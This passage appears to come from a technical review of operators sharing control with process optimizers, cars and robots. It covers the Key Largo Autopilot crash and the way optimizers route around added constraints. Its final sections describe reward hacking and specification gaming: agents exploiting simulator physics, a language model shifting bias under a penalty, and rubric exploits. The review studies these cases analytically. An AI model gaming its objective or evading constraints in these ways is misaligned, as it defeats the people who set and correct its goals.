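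To shorten this search, the group's tools show the gain matrix as a heatmap, with colours instead of numbers, because the sign of a gain usually matters more for diagnosis than its exact size. They also let the user filter and reorder the matrix by the current state of the limits, which hides variables that play no part in the optimizer's present solution.

Operators can compare what remains with the unit's normal pattern. When engineers commission a controller, they pair each important CV with the MV that should normally control it. If the MV paired with a troubled CV is at a limit, that limit is the first one to question. This works better for a single forgotten clamp than for a unit like Boder's cracker, where nearly every pairing would have been broken.

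Elnawawi and colleagues demonstrate the tools on industrial cases and compare them with current methods, mainly spreadsheets. The cases follow the workflow of engineers, who can spend an afternoon on a diagnosis. An operator has only minutes during an upset, and case studies cannot show how well the tools would work under that pressure.

### Experiments with people at the controls

In *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC)* (2020), Ranjan and Kaisare presented a simulated plant, built at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, for measuring how operators deal with an MPC. They observed that few studies had tried to systematically understand and quantify the difficulties operators have with it.

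The test bed's plant has two stirred reactors and a separator, with a recycle stream between them. Raw material A turns into the product B, which turns into an unwanted by-product C if the temperature is too high. The plant has nine measurements and nine control valves. Single loops control the levels and temperatures, and the MPC controls the product's composition by changing the temperature setpoints. Participants work at a screen like those in real control rooms, with a second screen that shows the MPC's actions in a table. The software records every keystroke, mouse movement and click. Researchers can add eye tracking and brain-wave recording, and can introduce disturbances and equipment failures. Ranjan, Das and colleagues later described the test bed in a journal article, *A testbed for studying the interactions between human operators and advanced control* (2023).

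The arrangement would suit an experiment on partial overrides, in which a participant could fix one reactor's temperature while the MPC adjusted the other setpoints, then predict where those setpoints would go. The conference summary describes the test bed's purpose and equipment but gives no such results. *Human-in-the-Loop*, another conference summary, describes an in-house experiment on supervisory decisions in a simulated vinyl acetate plant, with alarm floods and handovers between shifts. Its subject is also wider than the division of variables between a person and an optimizer.

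Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, did put people to work beside a learned adviser. They tested 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students with an average age of 25, on a simulated formaldehyde plant. All of them received 30 to 45 minutes of training and then handled three failures, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes. The volunteers were in four groups with increasing support:

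| Group | Alarms | Procedures | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not ranked | On paper | None |
| 2 | Ranked by priority | On paper | None |
| 3 | Ranked by priority | On screen | None |
| 4 | Ranked by priority | On screen | Bayesian network and reinforcement learning |

The first failure resembles a partial override. The automatic pressure control on a methanol tank stopped working, and the participant had to switch the nitrogen valve to manual and hold the pressure while a pump kept drawing methanol out. However, the participant was replacing a failed loop, and no optimizer was moving other variables in response.

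Researchers measured situation awareness in two ways. During each failure, they asked participants one question for each of Endsley's levels, usually at minutes 6, 8 and 12, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. After each failure, participants rated their own understanding, the demands on their attention and their spare attention. The questions are more useful for studying mode confusion, because someone who is confidently wrong about what the automation is doing will rate their own understanding highly.

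In the published results, the second group rated its procedures slightly more helpful than any other group did, including the group with the adviser. Amazu and colleagues left the effects on awareness, workload and performance to a later analysis, so the article does not show whether the adviser helped. Comparing awareness scores will require care, because the group with the adviser answered different questions at the first two levels, explaining the adviser's suggestions rather than the alarms. Students with less than an hour of training may also respond to advice differently from operators with years of experience on one unit.

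The last question, the same for everybody, was what would now change in the system and why. It would be a good question to ask after a partial override. With an MPC running, the researchers could score the answer against the values where the optimizer would settle.

### Does a share of the work keep operators sharp?

One argument for leaving operators part of the work is that people who only watch automation lose track of the process and are slow to take over when it fails. Amazu and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Endsley and Kaber for the claim that intermediate levels of automation reduce this risk. Cuypers, Boelen and Logist of the chemical company BASF write in *Exploiting Operator Training Systems in chemical plants* (2025) that automation and demographic change are reducing operators' experience and skill. The engineer quoted by Control Global made a similar point about operators who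 lose the feel for the MVs.

The opposing argument is that when control is divided, operators have to understand both the process and how the optimizer responds to their actions. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* notes that understanding an MPC's control loops is essential for the operator and takes up mental capacity. Without that understanding, the operator's actions are likely to lead to the surprises described above. Drivers who share control with a car have a similar problem.

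Research on levels of automation does not settle what operators know when control is divided. The framework ranks systems on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson (one of the Elucidator's designers) and Skraaning question whether the existing data on human performance are suitable for guiding the design of complex workplaces, and whether the framework is much use there. Although a partial override seems to belong in the middle of the scale, it divides the variables, whereas an intermediate level usually divides the steps of a task, for example by having the software propose and the person decide. During a partial override, the operator and the optimizer both go on making decisions at the same time about quantities that affect each other.

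The claim that overriding a variable keeps operators alert looks weak for most overrides. An operator who holds a valve by hand through an upset is involved, but one who types a tighter limit and turns to another screen is not, and a clamp left in place for weeks requires no attention.

The claim about skill has a further problem. In the column, an operator who adjusts reflux with the optimizer running learns that it barely changes the lower temperature. If the MPC then shuts off, the same adjustment has about six times the effect. Practice in a mixed state therefore teaches responses that hold only while the optimizer is running and the same variables are free. It may still teach a lot about the equipment, such as how a sticking valve behaves, but it is a poor substitute for practice in manual.

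None of the experiments above measured whether operators who regularly make partial overrides become more or less able to run the unit by hand. On the reasoning alone, the better way to keep the skill is to practise manual control on a simulator, the kind of training BASF has introduced, and to practise overrides separately with a copy of the optimizer running. Trainees could then freeze the same valve in both settings and see how the results differ.

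Boder points out that when operators object to a controller's moves, the moves may be right and the operators may need training, or the controller may not account for something they know, such as which constraint to relieve first. He recommends that before building a controller, designers sit down with several shift operators and go through how they run the unit in manual. The designers would then learn which variables operators are likely to take back, and could work out beforehand what the optimizer will do with the rest.

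## Shared control in cars and remotely operated robots

Drivers and operators of remote robots also share control with software. They have fewer variables to follow than a plant operator, but often only seconds to sort out a misunderstanding. Designers divide control authority, each side's influence over the result, by assigning each side different variables, mixing both sides' commands into one, or having both sides push on the same wheel or handle.

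### Ways of dividing control

When control is divided by variable, the person and the automatic controller each handle different quantities, as when a driver steers and cruise control sets the speed. In *Less Is More*, Chipalkatty, Droge and Egerstedt mention a robot arm whose automatic controller handled five directions of movement while the operator handled the sixth. A partial override in a plant also divides control by variable, but the operator chooses the division while the unit is running.

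Input blending combines both commands into one:

$$u = a\,u_{\text{human}}+(1-a)\,u_{\text{machine}}$$

The weight $a$ runs from 0, where the machine decides alone, to 1, where the person does. For example, a robot heading for a pillar must turn at least 6 degrees left or right to miss it. The operator steers 10 degrees left and the machine 10 degrees right. With equal weights, the commands cancel and the robot hits the pillar, although either command alone would have avoided it. At $a = 0.7$, the robot turns 4 degrees left and still hits. It misses the pillar only if $a$ is at least 0.8 or at most 0.2.

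An operator whose joystick seems to have no effect will probably push harder. If the operator's and machine's commands have equal weight and the machine is steering 10 degrees right, the operator must command 30 degrees left to turn the robot 10 degrees left. If the machine then switches to steering 10 degrees left, the robot swings 20 degrees left. This resembles integral windup, in which a controller's integral term keeps growing while its output cannot reach the valve.

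Haptic shared control lets both sides apply force to the same wheel or handle. In a simple model, the driver's arms and the machine's motor each act like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle that side wants. If the driver wants angle $\theta_h$ with stiffness $k_h$, and the machine wants $\theta_m$ with stiffness $k_m$, the wheel comes to rest where the two torques balance:

$$k_h(\theta_h-\theta)+k_m(\theta_m-\theta)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta=a\,\theta_h+(1-a)\,\theta_m,\qquad a=\frac{k_h}{k_h+k_m}$$

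The blending formula applies here too, but the driver can change $a$ by gripping harder. With invented stiffnesses of 0.2 newton-metres per degree on both sides and the same opposed aims of 10 degrees, the wheel stays centred and the driver feels a pull of 2 newton-metres. If the driver stiffens to 0.8 newton-metres per degree, the wheel turns 6 degrees towards the driver's aim and the pull rises to 3.2 newton-metres. The model leaves out the forces from the tyres, which a real driver also feels. The two sides' forces can still cancel, but the driver feels the opposition, whereas a joystick operator has to infer it from the robot's movement.

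### Overriding half of a car's control

A car with adaptive cruise control and lane centring steers and sets its own speed. If the driver presses the accelerator, the cruise control can yield while the lane centring keeps steering. In some designs the driver can also end the lane centring by turning the wheel, while the cruise control holds the speed. Both are partial overrides, and the function that stays on has to handle the speed or steering the driver chooses.

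Pressing the accelerator makes steering harder. Raising the speed from 45 to 62 mph nearly doubles both the sideways force needed in the same curve and the braking distance, since both grow with the square of the speed. A lane-centring function that works at 45 mph may not work at 62 mph.

Overriding the steering is riskier if the driver doesn't realize that the lane centring has stopped. Suppose a car is travelling at 62 mph with 0.9 metres between its side and the lane marking. If the driver steers around a pothole and lets go of the wheel with the car angled 2 degrees towards the marking, the car crosses it in about a second. The speed stays steady, so the car still feels as if it is driving itself.

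### The Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee's Tesla Model S ran through a T-intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes how the driver and the car shared control before the impact.

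McGee had switched on Autopilot, which combined adaptive cruise control with a lane-centring function called Autosteer. On this type of road the cruise control held the car to 45 mph. McGee overrode this cap by pressing the accelerator, bringing the car to 62 mph while Autosteer kept steering. Both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged when the pedal is pressed by 20%, and that McGee never pressed it further.

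After six seconds of such an override, the car displays an alert on the dash that the cruise control will not brake. McGee's car displayed this alert about 66 seconds before the impact, enough time to travel more than a mile at 62 mph. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car's system detected a stop sign, the road's edge, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot aborted with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds, or some 150 feet, before the impact.

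More than six years later, the two sides still disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled Autopilot's speed control and the emergency braking, or only the 45 mph cap. McGee testified that he knew it was his job to react to stop signs and that the car could not stop in all circumstances. He also said he had believed that with Autopilot on, the car would stop for a parked car.

A car that shares control also has to predict what its driver will do. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, explained in 2016 that with Autosteer off, the car cannot predict whether the driver will swerve around an obstacle, so it brakes only at the last moment. With Autosteer on, it can calculate its own path and brake earlier. At Key Largo, the car was steering, but the driver was pressing the accelerator as the car approached the end of the road.

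The steady steering may also have removed a warning. The court found a reasonable basis for an expert's conclusion that McGee was likely more distracted with Autopilot on, since without it he would have had to keep his hands on the wheel more or risk drifting out of his lane. This resembles the camouflage that Bainbridge described in process plants. But the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have crashed without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. One of those experts, Mary Cummings, had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users.

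Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers repeatedly showed jurors at the trial video of what the car had detected. Tesla answered that McGee was fully at fault because he was pressing the accelerator. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) added that no car in 2019 could have braked automatically for objects off the road and outside its lane, and that no car would have stopped while its driver was telling it to go.

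Tesla's strongest argument is that a driver pressing the accelerator should usually override the car's braking. A car that braked anyway could stop someone from pulling out of the path of a truck. Besides challenging that rule, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla could have blocked Autopilot on a road it was not designed for, and could have monitored the driver's attention better than by sensing torque on the wheel. A driver can satisfy such a sensor by resting a hand on the wheel while looking at the floor.

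In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The award was $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Jalopnik, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict (The Daily Record, 2026, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). The case then went to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the plaintiffs argued that the jury had enough evidence that Autopilot's image misled the driver (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November 2026 Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

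In an article about a later lawsuit in Texas, The Next Web (2026) judged that a driver's foot on the accelerator would once have been a complete defence for the manufacturer but no longer settles who is at fault. This is a forecast of how such cases will go, because a jury's verdict does not bind other courts. Still, it suggests that a manufacturer cannot count on an override to shift all the responsibility to the person who overrides.

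### What US regulators found

The court also quoted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which had investigated Autopilot across many crashes and found a "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority". Autopilot did much of the driving and was easy to switch on, which encouraged drivers to trust it, but its checks on their attention were too weak. In the crashes NHTSA studied, drivers had often taken evasive action late or not at all.

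The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, had recommended in an earlier case that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and better detect whether the driver is engaged. Tesla voluntarily recalled cars after NHTSA's preliminary findings but did not restrict Autopilot by type of road. NHTSA counted 20 crashes after the recall, 14 of which involved frontal collisions or inadvertent disengagement.

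Most of this concerns inattention and excessive trust. Inadvertent disengagement comes closest to mode confusion, because a driver who turns off a function by accident may keep relying on it. The count combines these cases with frontal crashes, so it doesn't show how common they were.

### Guides, barriers and guesses about the operator's goal

Designers of remotely operated robots can restrict the operator's command directly. A virtual fixture is a software guide or barrier that works like a ruler guiding a pencil. A guiding fixture might pass on all movement along a planned path but only a tenth of the movement across it. If the operator pushes the joystick 45 degrees away from the path, the robot then moves about 6 degrees away from it. If the fixture passes on none of the sideways movement, the robot can move only along the path.

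A barrier fixture restricts the operator only near forbidden regions. Chipalkatty and colleagues describe a smart wheelchair that projects the user's intended velocity onto a safe set and stops the chair if necessary. This avoids collisions effectively, but they warn that it may prevent the user from ever reaching the goal. A safety filter around a learned policy has the same weakness, since it keeps the plant within limits without ensuring that it reaches a useful state.

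In shared autonomy, the machine estimates what the operator is trying to do and helps them do it. In one method, policy blending, the machine's command in the blending formula is based on its estimate of the operator's goal. The machine's share can grow as the estimate becomes more certain. If the operator is moving a robot arm towards one of two cups and the software picks the wrong one, the operator has to work against the machine's commands until the estimate changes.

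Chipalkatty and colleagues built this kind of help into an MPC. The controller predicts the operator's next joystick commands, then looks for the closest sequence of commands that takes the robot to one of several known goals. They prove that the robot reaches a goal under certain conditions, one of which is that the operator does not drive it away after it arrives.

They tested it with ten operators, who drove a small wheeled robot to three goals in a set order. On the way, each operator also had to visit a fourth point that the controller had no data on. The simplest version assumed that the operator would hold the joystick in its present position. Two others fitted a model to the operator's recent commands, one of them with a planning horizon that varied. Operators finished fastest, and reported the least workload on a standard questionnaire, with the simplest version:

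| Controller | Mean time to finish | Mean workload score |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick assumed to stay put | 46.5 s | 30.7 |
| Manual control | 60.8 s | 51.4 |
| Fitted model, fixed horizon | 76.3 s | 51.4 |
| Fitted model, varying horizon | 77.1 s | 53.6 |

Chipalkatty and colleagues attribute the result to the complex feedback between the prediction and the person, who reacts to what the prediction makes the robot do. Their formula suggests a more specific reason. For a robot at position $x$ whose command simply adds to its position, a goal $b$ and a horizon of $N$ steps, the formula reduces to

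$$u=\frac{b-x}{N}+(v-\bar v)$$

where $v$ is the operator's present command and $\bar v$ is the average of the predicted ones. If the controller assumes that the joystick stays put, $v$ equals $\bar v$ and the second term vanishes. The operator's command then only selects the goal, because the software calculates a command for each goal and applies the one closest to the operator's. With a fitted model, the joystick also pushes the robot about, but only as far as the present command differs from the predicted average. The same push could therefore have a different effect each time, which would be hard to learn.

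The operators all reached the extra point too, so either they steered there by switching between goals or the robot's software differed from the formula in some detail. If the formula is right, operators had the least continuous influence under the controller they most often preferred and trusted. None of them preferred or trusted manual control. The study measured speed, workload, preference and trust, but not whether operators felt in control. The operators could see the whole course from where they sat. Someone who wanted the robot to do something other than reach a goal might have judged the same help differently.

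### When the person and the software disagree about who should drive

Some systems pass the whole task back and forth between the operator and the software. Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, tested two ways of deciding when to switch on a simulated ground robot, which could follow waypoints by itself or take commands from a joystick. Either the operator or the software could switch at any time, and neither had the final say. One version switched when the robot's performance fell below that expected of an expert. The other was predictive and chose the better mode for the next stretch of the path based on difficulties there, such as rough ground or a noisy sensor.

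A conflict for control occurred when the operator reversed a switch that the software had just made. Participants had to say "conflict" aloud, and an experimenter independently counted reversals within two seconds. Fifteen people took part, and 14 gave usable data:

| Measure (mean) | Reactive switching | Predictive switching |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by the experimenter | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Conflicts reported by the operator | 3.9 | 1.7 |
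| Time to finish | 171 s | 178 s |
| Share of time in manual control | 36% | 45% |
| Response time on a second task | 7.9 s | 10.4 s |

Conflicts fell by more than half on both measures, but operators did not finish faster, and they answered a side task about rotated shapes more slowly. Ramesh and colleagues attributed the slower answers to the extra time in manual control. Nine participants preferred the predictive version, one preferred the reactive version and four had no preference.

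The setup favoured the predictive version, because the researchers had coded in the type of difficulty in each stretch of the path, while the reactive version had to wait for the robot to run into it. A predictor working from its own cameras would make mistakes and probably cause more conflicts. The participant who preferred the reactive version said its mistakes were silly and easy to spot, while the predictive version's might be smarter and harder to detect. Operators counted fewer conflicts than the experimenter did, which suggests that people forget or fail to notice some of their own disagreements with the software.

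### What carries over to plants

In both the Key Largo crash and the furnace illustration, the automation kept one result steady, the lane position or the stream temperature, while an override made something else worse. The car's software registered the override and displayed it once. A plant display would have the same weakness if it showed a clamp only when the operator set it and then looked normal. The status of each overridden variable should stay in view for as long as the override lasts.

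In a plant, too, it can be unclear whether the operator or the optimizer had control. If lawyers and engineers with a car's log data can disagree about which of a few functions were active, a shift team will struggle to reconstruct which of 40 manipulated variables an MPC could move at a given time. Recording the status of every variable at each cycle would settle most such questions. Plants could also use the robot researchers' measure and count how often operators reverse an optimizer's move soon after it. A rising count would suggest a missing constraint or a bad model, but it would leave out cases where operators disagree and do nothing.

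When a driver overrides cruise control with the accelerator, the override ends as soon as the driver lifts off, but a clamp in a plant stays until somebody removes it. A plant operator usually has minutes or hours to notice that a unit is drifting, whereas McGee had 1.65 seconds after the last alert. Designs that take over in an emergency or give increasingly loud warnings suit cars better than plants.

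Averaging two commands can fail badly near an obstacle but is less dangerous in a plant with a linear model. If two complete sets of MV values both satisfy linear limits, any average of them does too, whereas the average of two paths around opposite sides of a pillar can go through it. This doesn't hold for on/off equipment, because a plant can't run one and a half pumps. If an operator and an optimizer blended their commands for only one valve, the optimizer would adjust the others to compensate.

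Dividing control by axis is also easier to learn in a car, which has only two variables to divide, than in a large MPC, whose responses change each time an operator freezes a variable.

The shadow price that a steady-state optimizer calculates for a clamped variable is comparable to the torque a driver feels through a shared steering wheel. In the spring model, that torque equals the rate at which the machine's cost would fall if the driver let the wheel move towards the machine's angle. The shadow price is the same kind of quantity for the plant's cost as the operator relaxes the clamp. The driver feels the torque without looking for it, but the operator feels no such force and has to find the shadow price on a display, where it may be several pages in.

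## When an optimizer finds a way around an added constraint

A shared steering wheel keeps pulling because the machine's target angle stays the same while the driver holds the wheel at a different angle. Clamping a plant variable also leaves the optimizer's objective unchanged, and the optimizer may still pursue it through other variables. This is how the furnace controller ended up heating the tube that the operator was trying to cool. AI safety researchers have named this general pattern, and their argument helps predict which added limits will fail.

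### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an explanatory article by Eliezer Yudkowsky on Arbital, describes a hypothetical AI with the goal of making people happy. When it plans to give them heroin, the programmers add a penalty for that, and it plans to give them cocaine instead. After further penalties, it plans a new drug that is not on the list, and then plans to pay people to administer heroin. Each time, it switches to whichever unpenalized plan is most like the forbidden one.

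Applied to a limit that an operator adds, the argument has three premises:

1. The objective stays the same.
2. The limit forbids one means of serving the objective, but not the result the operator wants to avoid.
3. Another means scores nearly as well and has the same unwanted result.

If all three hold, the optimizer switches to the other means and the unwanted result comes back.

The furnace is an example of what happens when one of them fails. Its stream temperature is $2u_1+u_2$ and its tube temperature is $u_1+1.5u_2$. The controller holds the stream at its target, and the operator wants a cooler tube.

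| What the operator does | What breaks the argument | Burner 1 | Burner 2 | Stream | Tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps burner 1 at −5 | Nothing | −5 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Caps burner 1 at −5 and lowers the stream's target by 10 | The objective has changed | −5 | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Limits the tube to −5 | The limit covers the result | +2.5 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Caps burner 1 at −5 and burner 2 at 0 | No other means is free | −5 | 0 | −10 | −5 |
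| Caps burner 2 at −5 | The other means heats the tube less | +2.5 | −5 | 0 | −5 |

Capping burner 2 blocks only a means, yet it works exactly as well as the limit on the tube. The controller does find a substitute, but this time the substitute is the one the operator would have chosen. So a limit on a means can be a good one. What matters is the share of the operator's effect that compensation brings back:

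$$r = 1-\frac{\text{effect on the result with the CVs held}}{\text{effect on the result with the other MVs fixed}}$$

This equals $1-1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the relative gain. For the tube, $r$ is 3 at burner 1, so compensation heats the tube by three times as much as the cut cooled it. At burner 2, $r$ is one third. When an operator of the three-MV distillation column cuts heat, $r$ is about 1.2 for the lower temperature and −0.35 for the pressure drop, so compensation more than cancels the cut's effect on the temperature but adds to its effect on the pressure drop.

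The substitute also has to be worth using. If the stream's temperature has an allowed range instead of a target, and heat from burner 2 costs more than it earns, the controller lets the stream cool to its lower limit before using burner 2.

### How near the new strategy is

After an operator adds a constraint, the optimizer picks the allowed plan with the best score, regardless of how far it is from the plan the constraint ruled out. The new plan is near the old one only if small changes in a limit produce small changes in the best plan.

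Linear programs mostly behave this way. *Approximation Algorithms for Right-Hand-Side Parametric Linear Programming Problems* (2026) proves that the optimal cost is a continuous, piecewise linear and convex function of the limits, so tightening a limit slightly raises the optimal cost only slightly. *Continuity in Parametric Linear Programming* (2024) shows that a continuous optimal value makes the set of optimal plans upper semicontinuous, which means roughly that the best plans under a slightly different limit lie close to the set of best plans under the present one. If that set contains a single plan, the plan moves continuously as the limit tightens.

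A small change to a limit can still shift the optimizer's plan a long way. In the ill-conditioned example from O'Connor's group, lowering a limit by 0.2 shifted the planned change in one manipulated variable by 20 units.

Ties are another exception. Suppose heat costs the same from two burners, so every split between them is optimal. If the fuel price at burner 1 rises by one percent, the cheapest plan uses burner 2 as far as the limits allow. *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* (2026) gives an example in which a whole face of equally good plans shrinks to one distant corner in this way. It also proves that the set of plans within a fixed margin of the lowest cost moves continuously as prices change. So a plan close to the old one, and almost as cheap, still exists after the price change, and a solver that penalizes movement can pick it.

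In a nonconvex problem, the best plan can jump even if no two plans tied for best beforehand. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cracker's profit has two peaks, 100 at a riser temperature of 550 °C and 95 at 520 °C, and falls by 1 for each degree away from either. If an operator caps the temperature at 546 °C, the best plan is to run at the cap and earn 96. With a cap of 544 °C, running at the cap earns 94, so the best plan is to run at 520 °C. Lowering the cap by 2 °C therefore lowers the best temperature by 26 °C, but profit falls only from 96 to 95, so a profit display would barely show the change.

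Whether the unit jumps depends on how the software searches. A solver that improves the previous plan in small steps would probably stay at 544 °C. One that compares many scattered candidates, like the cooling-plant controller that Luo's group tested, is more likely to find the distant peak. "Nearest" therefore fairly describes most linear MPCs, but it is a risky assumption for equipment that switches on and off or has several good ways to run.

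### Which controllers search

Arbital's argument applies only if the optimizer keeps searching after the block. An MPC searches at every cycle, so it can find a substitute within a minute of the operator's change.

A trained policy that no longer learns cannot search for a new way around the limit. The unwanted result can still return, but only through responses the policy learned in training, as happened with the furnace policies that respond to the stream's temperature.

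Retraining under the new limit restarts the search, usually in a simulation and over far more trials than an MPC makes in a shift. The search can find routes around the limit that nobody put in a gain matrix, including some that exist only in the simulation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts from machine-learning research, describes an agent trained inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The agent learned to move so that the imitated monsters sometimes never fired, and the researchers noted that such a policy fails in the actual game. Engineers can test a retrained policy before it runs the plant, whereas an MPC applies its substitute at once.

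### Learned systems that met a ban with a substitute

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a network that scores answers roughly as people would and tends to favour long ones. The researchers trained a small language model with a length penalty at two strengths. Its answers became shorter but expressed more confidence, and it got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

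Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction removed a bias or only moved it. They found that none of 30 published works on such corrections reported the evidence needed to tell. They recommend testing the retrained model's own answers and tracking several features at once. A plant has the same problem on a smaller scale. Checking the clamped variable only confirms that the clamp holds, so engineers have to compare the other variables after the unit has settled.

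When a constraint blocks one strategy, an optimizer's substitute can be very different. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders won by carrying a wall away from the seekers forever. The researchers enclosed the area and penalized leaving it. Later the hiders learned to push ramps out through the enclosing wall so that the seekers could not use them, and the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes. Both new strategies exploited faults in the simulated physics, whereas the first had exploited the missing boundary.

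Another of their cases is weaker evidence than it looks. StarCraft agents rewarded for damage let enemy shields recover so they could damage them again. Dharna and colleagues say that after the researchers patched this, the agents found a way to leave the controlled area, which handed their units to the game's own competent software. But the researcher who describes the second exploit places it in the first experiments, without the damage reward, so it may not have been a response to the patch.

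Repeated patching can work, but slowly. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) repairs the written criteria used to score a language model's answers, then attacks the repaired version. The attack found another exploit in 247 of 293 first-round cases. But over successive repairs, the exploiting answer's average lead over the honest one fell from 0.43 to 0.01. The honest answer scored higher on 33% of these tasks after repair, up from 0.1% before, so the exploiting answer usually still scored at least as well.

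Other tests are more encouraging. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) closed off several routes at once for language-model agents, and the rate of exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% with no measurable loss of task success. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), training penalised the model whenever the unwanted behaviour itself was detected, and the model's true performance recovered and kept improving. That penalty depends on a reliable detector, much as a limit on the tube depends on a thermometer. Even a crude fix can be enough when the next-best option is the intended one. Dharna and colleagues describe a Pokémon-playing agent that earned its novelty reward by watching animated flowers and water. It began exploring the map after its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new.

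These cases show that substitution happens and sometimes stops. Dharna and colleagues chose accounts that were surprising, so the collection can't show how often a patch fails. None of the systems ran a plant.

### The theory of incomplete objectives

An operator who clamps one variable after another is trying to repair an objective that leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation with a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only $J$ of them. Improving any attribute uses some of a limited resource, which forces trade-offs.

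Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles at some point, every attribute the objective leaves out is at its minimum there. The proof is that if one of these attributes were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resource to raise an attribute the objective includes, and score higher.

Suppose a furnace has 10 units of some resource to divide between throughput $a$ and tube life $b$, and the owner values the split at $\sqrt a+\sqrt b$. The optimizer's objective includes only throughput.

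| | Throughput | Tube life | Worth to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| Best split | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Where the optimizer stops | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The optimizer's early moves help, but the harm from its later moves outweighs that benefit, so an owner who judged it only on the early moves would be pleased with it.

The second theorem shows that this must end badly, whichever incomplete objective the person chooses, if two conditions hold. Any large enough change must be impossible or undesirable, and some attribute the objective omits must be able to fall far enough to matter. The first condition usually comes from diminishing returns, and it fails if both worth and resource use are linear, as in the models most plants run. The second is also doubtful in a plant, because alarms and interlocks stop many variables well before their worst values.

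The model's assumption about resources doesn't always hold either. In the furnace with two burners, capping burner 2 cooled the tube without lowering the stream's temperature, because the two results did not compete. An omitted result may therefore improve, stay the same or get worse, depending on the gains. The theorems are better read as a reason to check omitted results than as a prediction that all of them will get worse.

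Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to hold every unmentioned attribute constant. In an MPC, this means keeping each unmentioned attribute within a narrow range around its present value, which requires a measurement and a model of it. The second is for the person to update the objective at regular intervals, naming the attributes that currently matter most at the margin. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the updates. If the robot may waste resources, the person can guarantee no better than zero gain, which they get by switching it off immediately.

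Operators who adjust limits throughout a shift apply something like the second remedy. It stops working if nobody revisits the limits, as happens with a forgotten clamp. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws a parallel with contracts, which must also turn an intended goal into terms someone can apply.

### How far the argument applies to plants

Yudkowsky assumes a domain too rich for anyone to list every relevant alternative, and a goal nobody can state exactly. His exception is tic-tac-toe, where a designer can check every square and be sure that none is a close substitute for the centre. A unit with three MVs is closer to tic-tac-toe than to the open world. The optimizer cannot invent a new means either, since it can move only the MVs that engineers gave it, within their limits. Arbital recommends this kind of design, which lists permitted strategies instead of adding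 to a list of forbidden ones.

Engineers have listed the permitted moves but have not limited their results. With 10 free MVs and 4 CVs held at targets, the optimizer has six independent ways to move the unit. Clamping one MV leaves five, and in general each can change a result that the controller does not regulate. An operator using only clamps might have to remove all six, whereas one limit on the result applies however the optimizer moves the unit.

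Engineers can also print an MPC's objective and limits, which they cannot do for an AI whose goals lie in the weights of a neural network. This helps anyone with time to solve the problem again with the proposed limit. It helps an operator less, because reading the objective does not reveal the plan the MPC will choose.

The best answer to the argument is probably to add the unwanted result to the controller as a CV. That works in the furnace, but only for the tube that engineers included as a CV. Suppose a second tube warms by 2 degrees per unit of fuel at burner 1 and by 0.4 at burner 2. When the controller cools the first tube by 5 degrees, the second gets 3 degrees hotter. If engineers also limit the second tube's temperature rise to 0, the controller cannot keep the stream on target and leaves it 2.3 degrees cold. This conflict between protecting both tubes and heating the stream was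 not visible when only the first tube had a limit.

Incomplete checks cause the same trouble in research. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a search system that exploited the fact that the software tested constraints only at separate points, although they were supposed to hold everywhere. A row of thermometers along a tube also measures the temperature only at separate points.

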